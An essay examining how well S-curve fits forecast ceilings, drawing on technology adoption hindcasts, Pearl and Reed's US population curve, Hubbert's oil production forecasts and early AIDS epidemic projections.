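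Five noise-free readings from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100, taken at t = -4, -3, -2, -1 and 0, run from 1.8 to 50 and so cover the lower half of the curve. A Gompertz curve with a ceiling of about 4,500 passes through the first, third and fifth readings and within 5 per cent of the other two. With 10 per cent noise, no measure of fit could reliably identify the right curve. Two time units after the last reading, the logistic curve is at 88 and the Gompertz curve is at 148, and the gap keeps widening.

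Those readings would cover enough of the curve to meet Debecker and Modis's requirement. The 20 per cent error figure therefore holds only if the forecaster already knows that the process is logistic, and the data up to the halfway point may not show that it is.

### Thresholds that depend on the answer

Rules of thumb for when to trust a fit usually name a share of the ceiling. Tátrai and Várallyay, in a 2020 paper on COVID-19, suggested that prediction becomes reliable once the level passes a third of the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues doubt this because that paper's own forecasts were far too low. Debecker and Modis require half, and a more cautious forecaster might require 60 per cent. In the table of standard errors, the error falls steadily, without an abrupt change at any of these thresholds. With 20 readings and 10 per cent noise, it reaches Debecker and Modis's standard between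 60 and 90 per cent of the ceiling. The right threshold depends on the noise, the number of readings and how much error the forecaster can tolerate.

A worse difficulty is that nobody can compute the share of the curve that the data cover without knowing K, which the forecast is meant to estimate. In 2007, Modis stated the condition as data covering about half of the "fitted" S-curve. But a fit that puts the ceiling too low also overstates how much of the curve is complete. In the example with three early readings, the last is at 12 per cent of the true ceiling. If that reading is 10 per cent too low, the fitted ceiling is 31 instead of 100, and the data appear to cover 35 per cent of the curve, so the forecast passes the one-third test only because its ceiling is too low.

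The half-way test is even easier to pass by mistake. Early fits tend to place the inflection point at the present, and a logistic curve is half complete at its inflection point. A forecaster who checked how much of the fitted saturation level had been reached would therefore find about 50 per cent at almost any stage of growth.

Sandberg and colleagues accept a threshold of this kind only when independent evidence sets the ceiling, as it might for a technology that everyone will certainly adopt. Even then, they say, the forecaster may need to know whether the curve is symmetric. Without independent evidence of the ceiling, a forecaster can still watch for the peak in growth per unit of time, which doesn't require estimating the ceiling. However, noise can hide the peak until well after it has passed, as it could have in Iowa.

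## Technology adoption forecasts re-run on completed histories

A hindcast re-runs a forecast on a product whose adoption is already complete or nearly complete. The researcher fits an S-curve to only the early readings and records the estimated ceiling. The researcher then adds the next reading and refits the curve, repeating this until the end of the series. If early fits gave reliable ceilings, the estimates would settle near the final level well before adoption reached it.

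A hindcast can make forecasting look easier than it was. The records may have improved since the original forecast would have been made. When Modis updated an S-curve for AIDS victims in the United States after ten years, he found that his old data had been revised by up to 80 per cent. A forecaster also has to choose what to fit. Modis fitted S-curves to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and to its cumulative revenue, and got forecasts he called "dramatically different". Someone who already knows the outcome can pick the version that would have worked. Long adoption records also tend to exist for products that succeeded.

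### Ceilings that move with the data

Much of the evidence concerns the Bass curve, whose parameters include the rates of independent buying (p) and imitation (q). *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 1997) starts from a suspicious pattern in earlier fits. The estimated ceiling was often close to the number of people who had adopted by the last observation. The estimated imitation rate tended to fall as researchers added later data, and to be lower where the estimated ceiling was higher.

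Estimates for twelve innovations changed as the data series grew longer. On average, when observed adoption rose by 10 per cent, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5 per cent, q (the imitation coefficient) fell by about 10 per cent and p (the innovation coefficient) rose by about 15 per cent. The estimated ceiling should not depend on how far adoption has got.

If that average held throughout the second half of a curve, and the final estimate was correct, a forecaster at the true halfway point would put the ceiling 30 per cent too low. Adoption would then appear to be 71 per cent complete instead of 50 per cent.

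*The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* (Bemmaor and Lee, 2001) gives successive Bass estimates for twelve named series. The table shows the first and last estimates of the ceiling, as a percentage of all potential adopters. The last column shows the level of the final fitted curve at its last reading, calculated from the paper's parameters. Readings are yearly unless marked.

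| Innovation | Readings in first and last fit | Ceiling, first fit (%) | Ceiling, last fit (%) | Level at last reading (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT scanners (half-yearly) | 11, 18 | 29.5 | 40.9 | 39 |
| Clothes dryers | 25, 29 | 22.9 | 27.8 | 25 |
| Compulsory schooling (four-yearly) | 10, 14 | 83.0 | 100 | 97 |
| Tetracycline (monthly) | 10, 17 | 77.7 | 87.6 | 85 |
| Colour television | 12, 17 | 90.0 | 95.2 | 88 |
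| Hybrid corn, 1943 series | 12, 15 | 92.9 | 94.8 | 93 |
| Accelerated school programmes | 9, 12 | 63.3 | 64.4 | 63 |
| Hybrid corn, 1948 series | 11, 14 | 100 | 96.1 | 95 |
| Mammography | 11, 14 | 57.6 | 53.3 | 53 |
| Foreign-language teaching | 9, 12 | 41.1 | 37.6 | 35 |
| Ultrasound | 11, 14 | 100 | 80.1 | 74 |
| Air conditioners | 32, 35 | 28.6 | 22.5 | 20 |

In all twelve series, sales had peaked before the first of these fits, so the forecaster had data from beyond the inflection point, which should have made the task much easier. Even so, the estimated ceiling changed by more than a tenth in six of the series. In four of them (CT scanners, clothes dryers, compulsory schooling and tetracycline), the later curves passed the ceiling estimated in the first fit. For compulsory schooling, one extra reading raised the estimate from 83 to 97 per cent.

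The CT scanner data show how such a fit can mislead a forecaster about its reliability. After 11 half-yearly readings, the fitted curve was at 80 per cent of its estimated ceiling, past a threshold of a third, a half or even 60 per cent. That level was only about 58 per cent of the ceiling estimated seven readings later.

The estimates rose in some series but fell in five, so a rule such as adding a fifth to every early ceiling would have worsened the forecasts for ultrasound and air conditioners.

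### Too little information or the wrong curve

An estimate of the ceiling may drift either because the data identify it only weakly, a problem Van den Bulte and Lilien call ill-conditioning, or because the Bass curve is the wrong model. The basic Bass curve ignores growth in the population, economic and marketing conditions, and differences between buyers. Van den Bulte and Lilien note that these omissions would also tend to make the estimates drift.

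To test whether the drift came from fitting the wrong curve, they simulated adoption that followed a Bass curve. The estimates still drifted by about as much as in the real series, so the drift can be explained without assuming a wrong curve. In conditions typical of marketing, the estimated ceiling could be 20 per cent too low and the imitation coefficient, q, 30 per cent too high.

They also fitted more flexible models to data from six real innovations, and the estimates drifted more, probably because the same few data points now had to determine more parameters. If the Bass curve's restrictive formula had been the main problem, relaxing it should have made the estimates steadier. This is good evidence that lack of information matters, but it doesn't show that the Bass curve was right for those six innovations, because a model can be wrong and also have too many parameters for the data.

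Bemmaor and Lee give more weight to the shape of the curve. They found that the direction of the drift depends on its skew, that is, on whether adoption trails off slowly after the peak or stops abruptly. They measured skew with a more general curve, the gamma/shifted Gompertz, in which the share of the ceiling reached by time t is

F(t) = (1 - exp(-bt)) / (1 + β exp(-bt))^α

When α = 1, this is the Bass curve, with b = p + q and β = q/p. Other values of α change the skew. The formula comes from assuming that people differ in their propensity to buy, and α and β describe how those differences are distributed.

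The link between skew and drift makes sense because a Bass curve driven mainly by imitation is nearly symmetric, which implies that sales will fall roughly as they rose. If sales fall more slowly than that, new readings land above the curve and the estimated ceiling goes up, while a faster fall brings it down.

The general curve's extra parameter usually improved short forecasts. One reading ahead, its average error was smaller than the Bass curve's in eight of the twelve series, larger in three and the same in one. It did worst, relative to the Bass curve, on the 1943 hybrid corn series, where its average error was two and a half times as large one reading ahead and almost five times as large three readings ahead. It still fitted the complete series slightly better than the Bass curve did, so choosing between them by goodness of fit would have meant picking the one with the worse forecasts.

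### Hybrid corn after adoption was complete

Griliches set the ceiling for hybrid corn in Iowa at 100 per cent after adoption there had finished. Adoption in the South had started late, so his ceilings there were forecasts. He found lower ceilings the further a state lay from the Corn Belt, and attributed them at least partly to differences in how profitable it was to switch to hybrids. Even the Alabama forecast was made late in adoption, which on his curve for the state had reached nearly nine-tenths of its 80 per cent ceiling by 1956.

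*The Impact of the 1936 Corn Belt Drought on American Farmers' Adoption* (Sutch, 2011) reports that hybrids covered 96.3 per cent of the country's corn land by 1960. Areas that stopped at 80 per cent could therefore have held at most 18.5 per cent of that land, even if farmers everywhere else had switched completely. We can't tell from the national figure whether Alabama was one of those areas, because a single state could have stayed at 80 per cent with little effect on the total.

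In *Hybrid Corn Revisited*, Dixon (1980) used later figures and better estimation methods to re-examine how fast hybrid corn was adopted and how far profitability explained the differences between states. Griliches's growth rates depended on the ceilings he had fixed beforehand, since the same adoption figures imply faster growth if the ceiling is lower.

The national record also shows how slowly adoption can approach saturation. Sutch puts hybrids at about 0.1 per cent of corn land in 1933 and 70 per cent roughly a decade after 1936. A logistic curve through those two points, with a ceiling of 100 per cent, would pass 96 per cent in 1950, but the Department of Agriculture's figure for 1960 is only 96.3 per cent.

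Late starters probably account for much of the difference. The South was still switching to hybrid corn long after Iowa had finished, so the national curve can be asymmetric even if each state's curve is fairly symmetric. Griliches noted in a footnote that a sum of logistic curves is not usually logistic. A forecaster who saw national growth slow as the Corn Belt neared full adoption could easily have mistaken the slowdown for the approach of a national ceiling.

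Hybrid seed also changed while farmers were adopting it. Sutch argues that hybrids had no clear economic advantage when farmers planted in 1936. One experimental hybrid proved tolerant of that year's drought, and the extra seed sales of 1937 and 1938 paid for research into varieties that did better in normal years, which gave farmers who had held out a reason to switch. In later field trials of 41 varieties that the seed company Pioneer introduced between 1934 and 1989, yields rose by an average of 1.16 bushels an acre for each later year of introduction.

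Griliches thought hybrids had been superior from the start, yielding 15 to 20 per cent more than ordinary corn. Sutch replies that none of the sources for that figure covered the years from 1932 to 1936. The objection is serious because the first farmers adopted hybrids in those years. If he is right, the shares recorded up to 1936 reflect the adoption of a different product from the one that later filled the market, and no curve fitted to those shares could have allowed for the change.

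### Predicting when sales will peak

A company planning production may need to know the year of peak sales more than the ceiling. Heeler and Hustad (1980), in *Problems in Predicting New Product Growth for Consumer Durables*, applied a popular model of product growth in an international setting. They found that it was unstable when data were limited and that it systematically underestimated the time to peak first-purchase sales.

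The biases that Van den Bulte and Lilien found in the Bass model would make forecasts of peak sales too early. In that model, sales peak ln(q/p) / (p + q) years after launch, which is 9.0 years if p = 0.01 and q = 0.4 a year. If the fit makes p 20 per cent too low, as it did in their simulations, and q 30 per cent too high, the estimate becomes 7.9 years, and a company using it would expect sales to start falling about a year too soon.

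The same biases make the estimated sales peak only 2 per cent too high. Peak sales depend on both the ceiling and the speed of adoption, and an overestimate of imitation almost cancels a ceiling that is 20 per cent too low. A forecaster can therefore predict peak sales well and still be badly wrong about how many people will eventually buy.

This helps reconcile the drifting ceilings with the model's early success. In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, Bass tested the model on eleven products and reported that it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well on historical data. Those results provide little evidence of how well it forecasts saturation. Where the data stop also matters, because a curve fitted to data that include the peak only has to reproduce the peak.

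A fitted curve can misdate the peak of sales even when the peak is already in the data. In ten of Bemmaor and Lee's series, the first fit put the peak within about one reading of its actual date. But for colour television, it put the peak at 7.4 years when sales had already peaked in year 5, and for tetracycline, it put the peak at 3.7 months instead of 7.

According to *Peak sales time prediction in new product sales* (2023), forecasters usually have only 5 to 10 years of early data, few enough for noise to seriously affect the predicted date of peak sales.

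### Growth curves compared with a straight line

A forecaster looking only a few years ahead could skip the S-curve and assume that the latest gain will repeat. The next table compares the two approaches on Bemmaor and Lee's series. For each innovation, the S-curve forecast extends the first fitted Bass curve to the date of the last reading. The straight-line forecast starts from the same point, repeats that curve's latest gain and is capped at 100 per cent. The errors are relative to the last fitted curve, which stands in for the actual data.

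| Innovation | Readings ahead | Error of Bass curve | Error of straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated school programmes | 3 | -1% | +39% |
| Hybrid corn, 1943 series | 3 | -2% | +8% |
| Colour television | 5 | -3% | +11% |
| Hybrid corn, 1948 series | 3 | +3% | +5% |
| Foreign-language teaching | 3 | +5% | +19% |
| Air conditioners | 3 | +5% | +7% |
| Mammography | 3 | +7% | +36% |
| Ultrasound | 3 | +14% | +25% |
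| Tetracycline | 7 | -10% | +8% |
| Clothes dryers | 4 | -12% | +1% |
| Compulsory schooling | 4 | -15% | +3% |
| CT scanners | 7 | -25% | +23% |

The Bass curve was closer in eight of the twelve series, with a median error of about 6 per cent compared with 10 per cent for the line. This advantage comes from data that already include the peak. The line, which makes no allowance for slowing growth, was too high in all twelve. It was still closer in the four series where adoption passed the first estimated ceiling, because growth there slowed less than the Bass curve implied.

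Errors also grow the further ahead the curve forecasts. For CT scanners, the first curve was 1 per cent below the refitted one after one reading and 25 per cent below it after seven. A record of good short-range forecasts is therefore weak evidence that the same curve can forecast a ceiling. Van den Bulte and Lilien consider the bias and drift large enough to make long-term uses of Bass-type models problematic.

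Modis is more optimistic, arguing that S-curves can forecast because niches in nature always fill completely under "natural circumstances", by which he means the kinds of events that occurred during the period the data cover. A rival's new product would usually qualify, but a nuclear war would not. This condition is sensible for any extrapolation, but it doesn't give the size of the niche, so CT scanners could fill theirs completely and still end up far above the first estimated ceiling.

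Information from outside the sales record can improve forecasts. *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) examined the time between a product's development and its launch. Products that waited longer had a lower p and took longer to reach peak sales. Adding this interval to a Bayesian model significantly improved forecasts made early in a product's life, when sales figures alone are a poor guide.

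A forecaster can also estimate p and q before any sales. *The Bass Model In Action* reports that the United States Department of Energy did this for solar batteries in 1980, using a survey of home builders. The department concluded that the technology was not yet good enough to spread by word of mouth, and postponed a planned large-scale introduction until the technology improved. The decision may have been sound, but it meant that the forecast could not be compared with the results of the planned launch.

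## Population and oil forecasts compared with what happened

Hindcasts show what a method would have predicted. Some forecasters also published predicted ceilings in advance, and those for the population of the United States and for oil production are now old enough to check.

### The American population

Pearl and Reed (1920), in *On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States*, fitted a logistic curve to the census counts from 1790 to 1910. They did not know that Verhulst had already derived the equation. Shulman (1997), in *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*, reprints their reasoning that people in a thinly populated country have many children and encourage others to immigrate, and that both tendencies weaken as the country fills up.

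Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, give the equation of the curve, with y in millions and x in years since 1780:

y = 197.27 / (1 + 67.32 exp(-0.03133x))

The fitted population curve has a ceiling of 197.27 million, which is 2.1 times the population at the last census in the data, in 1910. Its inflection point comes when 67.32 exp(-0.03133x) equals 1, where x is the number of years since 1780. This happens in 1914, only four years after that census. Early fits typically put the inflection point soon after the last observation and the ceiling at about twice the last observed value.

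The next table compares the forecasts with the census counts, which come from Texas A&M University's *U.S. Population Data*.

| Census | Forecast (millions) | Count (millions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | 105.7 | +2% |
| 1930 | 122.4 | 122.8 | 0% |
| 1940 | 136.3 | 131.7 | +4% |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 151.3 | -2% |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 179.3 | -11% |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 203.2 | -17% |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 281.4 | -34% |

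The first four forecasts were very good. But the population passed the curve's ceiling in about 1967, judging by the counts before and after that year, while the curve was still just below it even in 2100.

After the 1940 census, Pearl and colleagues refitted the curve to all sixteen counts. This lowered the ceiling to 184 million, which the population passed even sooner, in about 1962. They would not say which curve would give the better forecast for 1950. The old curve did, because the new one gave only 143.8 million.

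The 1920 curve matches the counts for 1790, 1850 and 1910 exactly, so applying the formula for three equally spaced readings to those counts gives the same ceiling. A 1910 count 5 per cent lower would have given a ceiling of 171 million, and one 5 per cent higher would have given 230 million. The next table applies the formula to the 1790 count, the latest count available and the one midway between them. It omits years that would require the 1870 count, because the two records of that count differ by more than a million.

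| Latest census | Population (millions) | Estimated ceiling (millions) | Estimated inflection point | Share of ceiling reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1850 | 23 | 431 | 1944 | 5% |
| 1890 | 63 | 251 | 1926 | 25% |
| 1910 | 92 | 197 | 1914 | 47% |
| 1930 | 123 | 188 | 1910 | 65% |
| 1970 | 203 | 257 | 1926 | 79% |
| 1990 | 250 | 296 | 1934 | 84% |

The estimated ceiling rose by more than half in the sixty years after 1930, although by 1930 the data already appeared to extend well past the inflection point. Estimates of a fixed ceiling should stabilize after that point. The estimate also depends on the fitting method. Texas A&M University's fit to all the counts up to 2000 has a ceiling of 442.5 million, but it gives a 1790 population of 7.8 million, about twice the actual number.

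Pearl and Reed had made their forecast on the condition that no "cataclysmic alteration of circumstances" intervened. In 1940 they listed climatic, geological, biological, economic and social changes as examples. Such a broad condition can excuse almost any failure, and it doesn't help a forecaster judge in advance whether the ceiling will hold.

The statistician Udny Yule suggested a more useful check in a 1925 address that Shulman also reprints. Percentage growth on a logistic curve falls from the start, so a population whose percentage growth is steadily rising is not following one. American growth per decade rose from 7 per cent in the 1930s to 15 per cent in the 1940s and 18 per cent in the 1950s. Forecasters could have seen that the curve had failed, but only after the 1950 census.

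### How Hubbert forecast oil production

M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, applied similar reasoning to oil. He started from cumulative production, Q, which is all the oil extracted so far. Q rises along an S-curve whose ceiling, K, is the total that producers will ever recover. Annual production, P, is the slope of that curve. It starts near zero, peaks at the inflection point of Q and falls back towards zero as Q levels off, so a graph of P over time is bell-shaped. The area under the whole bell equals K because it is the sum of every year's production.

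If Q follows a logistic curve, the logistic equation gives annual production directly:

P = r Q (1 - Q/K)

Production then peaks when producers have extracted exactly half of the recoverable oil.

In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, Hubbert (1956) drew the bell curve by hand on a grid. He did not use the logistic curve until 1959, according to *Testing Hubbert* (Brandt, 2006). Each rectangle on his graph for the United States represented 25 billion barrels, so a total production of 150 billion allowed six rectangles under the curve. Past production had already filled a little over two. Because production was still rising and the curve had to leave room for a long decline, Hubbert found it almost impossible to draw one that peaked much earlier or later than about 1965.

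Hubbert based the total of 150 billion barrels on geological estimates, not on the curve. L. G. Weeks of Standard Oil had estimated 110 billion barrels for the land area of the United States. Hubbert raised this to 130 billion, partly because recovery methods had improved, and added 20 billion for offshore fields. He therefore did not have to infer the ceiling from early production data, which constrain it only weakly, but his forecast depended on the geologists' figure.

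Hubbert also drew a curve for a total of 200 billion barrels, which delayed the peak only until about 1970. American producers had extracted 52.5 billion barrels by the start of 1956, including 2.42 billion in 1955. Logistic curves that match both figures peak in 1964 if the total is 150 billion barrels, in 1972 if it is 200 billion and in 1983 if it is 300 billion. *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* (Deming, 2023) cites a 1957 article reporting that the Department of the Interior considered 300 billion reasonable.

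For the world, Hubbert assumed a total of 1,250 billion barrels and put the peak at about the year 2000. This total was even less certain. Weeks had estimated about 1,000 billion a few years earlier, including 155 billion for the Middle East. Hubbert raised the Middle East figure to 375 billion because of new discoveries there, but called it only a rough order of magnitude.

### What happened to production

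American oil production peaked in 1970, as in the curve Hubbert drew for a total of 200 billion barrels. This was his most famous success, but he had introduced that total as a supposition. The curve peaked at 3 billion barrels a year, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away*, but actual production reached 3.5 billion. The total he had derived from the geological estimates, 150 billion barrels, put the peak five years too early.

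State regulation, as well as geology, influenced the date of the peak. Between 1957 and 1968, the Texas Railroad Commission's limits on oil output kept more than half of the state's production capacity idle. Without those limits, production could have risen earlier and perhaps peaked at a different time.

Production then fell for 38 years, to 1.8 billion barrels in 2008. Deming, a severe critic of Hubbert, reports that it recovered to 4.0 billion in 2018 and 4.5 billion in 2019. The 2019 figure was more than six times what Hubbert's higher curve implied for that year. By the end of 2021, cumulative production was 239 billion barrels, well above both of his totals. The 239 billion barrels include output from Alaska, which became a state in 1959, while accounts of Hubbert's success often refer only to the 48 adjoining states.

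World oil production did not peak around 2000 either. Deming gives production as 21.7 billion barrels in 1977 and 34 billion in 2018. The amount of oil in the ground is finite, so production must eventually decline, but Hubbert's forecast was wrong about the timing of the peak.

### Estimating the total from production

Later forecasters often estimated K from the production record itself, using a method called Hubbert linearization. Dividing the logistic equation for P by Q gives

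P/Q = r - (r/K) Q

If cumulative production Q follows a logistic curve, annual production P divided by Q falls in a straight line as Q rises. The forecaster plots P/Q against Q, draws a line through the points and extends it to the horizontal axis. P is zero there, so the value of Q at that point is the estimate of the saturation level K.

As with any logistic fit to early data, the forecaster has to extend the line far beyond the readings. Suppose there are two readings, taken when producers have extracted 10 and 20 per cent of the true total. If the second value of P/Q is 5 per cent too high, the estimated total is 60 per cent too high. If it is 5 per cent too low, the estimate is 26 per cent too low. With readings at 60 and 70 per cent of the total, the same errors make the estimate only 7 per cent too high or 5 per cent too low.

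The points on a real plot don't all lie near a line. Cumulative production is small at first, so P/Q can change sharply from year to year. Resilience's *M. King Hubbert's Lower 48 Prediction Revisited* describes the data as becoming linear only "with time". So a forecaster has to decide which points to leave out, and a slightly different choice can change the intercept a lot.

*In Defense of the Hubbert Linearization Method* (Brown and Khebab, June 2007) used this method and concluded that the world was "probably now in terminal decline", though it allowed that the overall decline might be quite gradual. Eleven years later, in 2018, production was 34 billion barrels. Sandberg and colleagues collected many predictions of an imminent world peak and found that production had kept increasing as forecasters continued to make them. Not all of those predictions came from fitted S-curves, so the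 collection is evidence about peak-oil forecasting in general as well as about curve fitting.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as oil. As Brandt explains, Colin Campbell, who revived Hubbert's approach in the 1990s, forecast only "conventional" oil and treated heavy oil and deep offshore fields separately. Economists were more interested in total supply, including substitutes. A forecast for conventional oil can therefore be more accurate than it looks when compared with total production, but it cannot support a claim that total supply is about to fall.

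### Many curves fit the same record

Brandt tested whether oil production follows a bell-shaped curve in 139 regions, ranging from American states to continents. He fitted six models to each region by least squares. Three were symmetric: Hubbert's bell, a straight-line rise and fall, and an exponential rise and fall. The other three were versions of these that allowed the decline to be faster or slower than the rise.

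Brandt found that a symmetric bell curve fitted oil production in Wyoming well, while straight lines fitted Southern Europe, exponentials fitted the Caribbean, and an asymmetric bell fitted Alabama. He also rejected a common theoretical argument for the bell curve, that the combined output of thousands of producers acting at random should follow a normal curve. That would require producers to act independently, but they respond to the same prices, regulations and political decisions.

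Brandt emphasised that he was testing how well the models fit historical data, not how accurately they forecast. He also excluded regions where production did not follow a single rise and fall, because none of his models allowed for a second peak. This was reasonable for comparing models, but a forecaster who has seen only one peak cannot know whether a second will follow.

A single figure for total oil production could not be determined even from the American record, which unusually includes decades of data after a peak. Bartlett (2000), in *An Analysis of U.S. and World Oil Production Patterns Using Hubbert-Style Curves*, compared two bell-shaped curves and found that their results differed by less than the typical error of the fits. In 1981, Wiorkowski had found a much larger disagreement between two flexible families of S-curves fitted to cumulative American production. They fitted equally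 well, but one had a ceiling of 445 billion barrels and the other 235 billion. Cumulative production had passed the lower figure by the end of 2021.

The problem also arises among curves from a single family, such as the logistic. Cleveland and Kaufmann (1991) fitted logistic curves to American oil production up to 1988, eighteen years after the peak. They varied the assumed total from 160 to 250 billion barrels, but the adjusted r², a measure of fit that allows for the number of parameters, changed only from 0.9880 to 0.9909. The curves would have been hard to tell apart by eye, even though they implied very different amounts of oil still to come.

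### Bad estimates and moving ceilings

A forecast of K can fail because the forecaster misjudges a fixed ceiling or because the ceiling itself changes. More data can correct the first error, but data collected before a ceiling changes may contain no sign of the change.

Both problems affected Hubbert's forecast. American production never exceeded 4.5 billion barrels a year between 2009 and 2021, so those thirteen years account for at most 58.5 billion of the 239 billion barrels. At least 180 billion had therefore been extracted by the end of 2008, when production was still falling, so the estimate of 150 billion was already too low.

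The total of 200 billion barrels was probably too low as well. Between 1970 and 2008, production fell by an average of about 1.7 per cent a year. If it had continued to fall at that rate, the country would have produced about another 100 billion barrels, for a total of at least 280 billion. Hubbert had expected better recovery methods to slow the decline after the peak, but neither of his totals allowed for that much extra oil.

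Even before 2009, some of the extra oil came from an increase in the recoverable total, K. Hubbert based his totals on the methods of the 1950s, which recovered only about a third of the oil underground. A total of 150 billion recoverable barrels therefore implied about 450 billion in the ground. Recovering half of that would have raised K to 225 billion without any new discoveries.

The change after 2008 was far more abrupt. Producers combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock by pumping in fluid at high pressure, to extract oil from shale and other rock that had not been permeable enough before. On a Hubbert linearization plot, P/Q should keep falling as Q rises, but for the United States it rose from at most 1.0 per cent in 2008 to at least 1.9 per cent in 2019. No line fitted to the earlier data could have predicted this rise.

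Price also affects the ceiling, because producers leave oil in the ground if it costs more to extract than it sells for. A higher price or a cheaper extraction method raises K even if the amount of oil underground stays the same. Griliches made the same point about hybrid corn. The geologist A. I. Levorsen warned in 1949, seven years before Hubbert's forecast, that estimates of undiscovered oil reflected the technology and geological knowledge of their time.

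Hubbert described how oil production in Illinois peaked twice. It rose after 1905 and then declined for about 25 years. Early prospectors relied on the few places where rock was visible at the surface. In 1937, companies began exploring with seismographs, which could locate promising structures beneath the glacial deposits. Production reached a new peak in 1940, about four times as high as the first according to Deming. A curve fitted to the first rise and fall would have predicted less than half of the state's total production.

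Hubbert expected a third production cycle in Illinois because geologists knew of deeper, unexplored rocks. He could not have predicted it from the production curve. A region with a known total amount of oil and no new technology could follow a single peak, so Deming goes too far in arguing that Hubbert's acceptance of multiple peaks left his national forecast without any basis. But Hubbert could not establish from production data that the United States was such a region.

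The American population forecast also had both problems. The 1910 data left a wide range of possible ceilings, and the conditions that determined population growth later changed. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* attributes the faster growth after 1930 to the United States being an open system, unlike the world as a whole. Pearl and Reed did include immigration among the causes of growth, but they wrongly assumed that it would keep weakening as the country filled up.

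### Where Hubbert's approach worked

Hubbert's forecast was still better than many of its rivals. Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament* lists later estimates of the American total, including 407 to 507 billion barrels from a 1961 Senate committee report and 885 to 1,000 billion implied by a 1962 letter from Vincent McKelvey of the United States Geological Survey. McKelvey's figures would have put the peak decades after 1970. Hubbert correctly warned that production would soon start falling, and it fell for almost four decades.

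It is too early to say whose estimate of the total was best. The United States had produced 239 billion barrels by 2021 and was still producing at a high rate. If it produces more than another 11 billion, which would take less than three years at the 2019 rate, the Interior Department's estimate of 300 billion will have been nearer than Hubbert's 200 billion.

The case for curve fitting is stronger in regions well past their peak, where the data already include most of the eventual production. Rutledge (2011) applied it to coal in *Estimating long-term world coal production with logit and probit transforms*. The logit transform is the logarithm that Griliches used to turn a logistic curve into a straight line, and the probit transform does the same for a cumulative normal curve. Rutledge argued that in mature coal regions, reserve figures based on measurements of coal seams had been too high,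 and that fits to past production had given better estimates of the eventual total.

This result is useful for forecasting how much coal people will mine, but it does not show that they stop because the coal has run out. Anthracite production in Pennsylvania closely followed a symmetric Hubbert curve even though much of the coal is still there. Deming cites a 1998 analysis by McCabe, who attributed the decline to falling demand. A fitted ceiling can therefore match eventual production even if depletion did not cause the decline, in which case a recovery in demand could raise the ceiling.

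Oil production in Ohio shows how long such a change can take to arrive. In 1956, Hubbert cited the state as an example of a completed rise and slow decline, with a peak in about 1896. Production later rose again, and in 2019 it exceeded 27 million barrels, more than in any year of the 1890s.

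## Epidemic forecasts made before the peak

The ceiling on an epidemic can change within weeks because people change their behaviour when a disease spreads, whereas the ceiling on oil production rose over decades as technology improved. Even recurring outbreaks are hard to forecast. *The Difficulties of Predicting the Outbreak Sizes of Epidemics* (2005) gives the example of meningitis in West Africa, where outbreaks occur every year but researchers still struggle to predict their final extent.

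### Why cumulative cases follow an S-curve

In the simplest model of an epidemic, infected people stay infectious and meet others at random. Cumulative cases then follow the logistic equation. The ceiling is the whole population, and the damping factor is the share of people still susceptible.

The susceptible-infected-removed (SIR) model adds people who have recovered or died and no longer pass on the disease. It depends mainly on R0, the number of people one infected person infects when everyone is susceptible. When only a share s of the population is still susceptible, that number falls to R0 × s, and once it drops below 1, the number of current infections starts to fall. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction of Epidemic Trends in COVID-19 with Logistic Model and Machine Learning*, cite an early R0 estimate of 2.28 for COVID-19. At that value, current infections would start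 to fall when 56 per cent of people had caught the disease, and the total ever infected would level off at about 86 per cent. Cumulative cases would follow an S-curve, though not an exactly logistic one.

Changes in behaviour can make the curve level off much lower. If people halved their contacts early on, R0 would fall to 1.14 and total infections would level off at about 24 per cent of the population. If people then went back to normal, 76 per cent would still be susceptible, each infected person would infect 1.7 others, and a second wave would begin. Cases recorded before the first change would show no sign of the lower ceiling or the second wave.

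Events outside the population can also slow an epidemic. *Bayesian Analysis for Inference of an Emerging Epidemic* examines citrus canker, a plant disease, in Florida. Its authors strongly suspected that the final slowdown in transmission was caused by major weather events, which nobody could have known about when the outbreak began.

### A symmetric curve for AIDS

In 1840, William Farr, who compiled statistics for the Registrar General of England and Wales, proposed that epidemics rise and fall in a roughly symmetric bell shape. *A model for the spread of infectious diseases compatible with case data* describes many later models that also assumed a normal curve without an epidemiological mechanism to justify it.

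In 1990, the epidemiologists Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir applied Farr's law to AIDS in the United States, using data that ran from 920 new cases in 1982 to 19,333 in 1987. On a normal bell curve, the ratio of each year's cases to the previous year's is multiplied by the same factor each year. *Lessons from previous predictions of HIV/AIDS in the United States and Japan* (Nishiura, 2007) gives the factor they used as 0.8647. They expected 21,978 cases in 1988, or 1.137 times as many as in 1987. Multiplying 1.137 by 0.8647 gives a ratio of 0.983 for 1989, so cases would start to fall that year. Repeating the calculation gives 921 cases in 1995, almost the same as in 1982. They estimated that the epidemic would total about 200,000 cases.

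All the data came from years when cases were rising, so the timing and speed of the predicted decline depended on the assumed shape and the estimated factor. With a factor of 0.95, the same calculation would have given about 12,800 cases in 1995.

The epidemic turned out to be much larger than forecast. Health departments had reported 206,392 cases by the end of 1991, according to *The Second 100,000 Cases of Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome*, a bulletin from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). By the end of October 1995, the count had reached 501,310, according to CDC's *First 500,000 AIDS Cases*. Some of the growth reflects broader definitions of AIDS, which CDC adopted in late 1987 and 1993, but the count had passed the forecast total before the 1993 change.

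The yearly forecast was even further off. Oncology NEWS International's *CDC Reports Most Recent AIDS Figures* gives an estimate of 62,600 new cases for 1995, 68 times the forecast. CancerNetwork reports that 1996 was the first calendar year that the incidence of AIDS-related opportunistic illnesses did not increase, whereas Bregman and Langmuir had expected AIDS cases to peak in late 1988.

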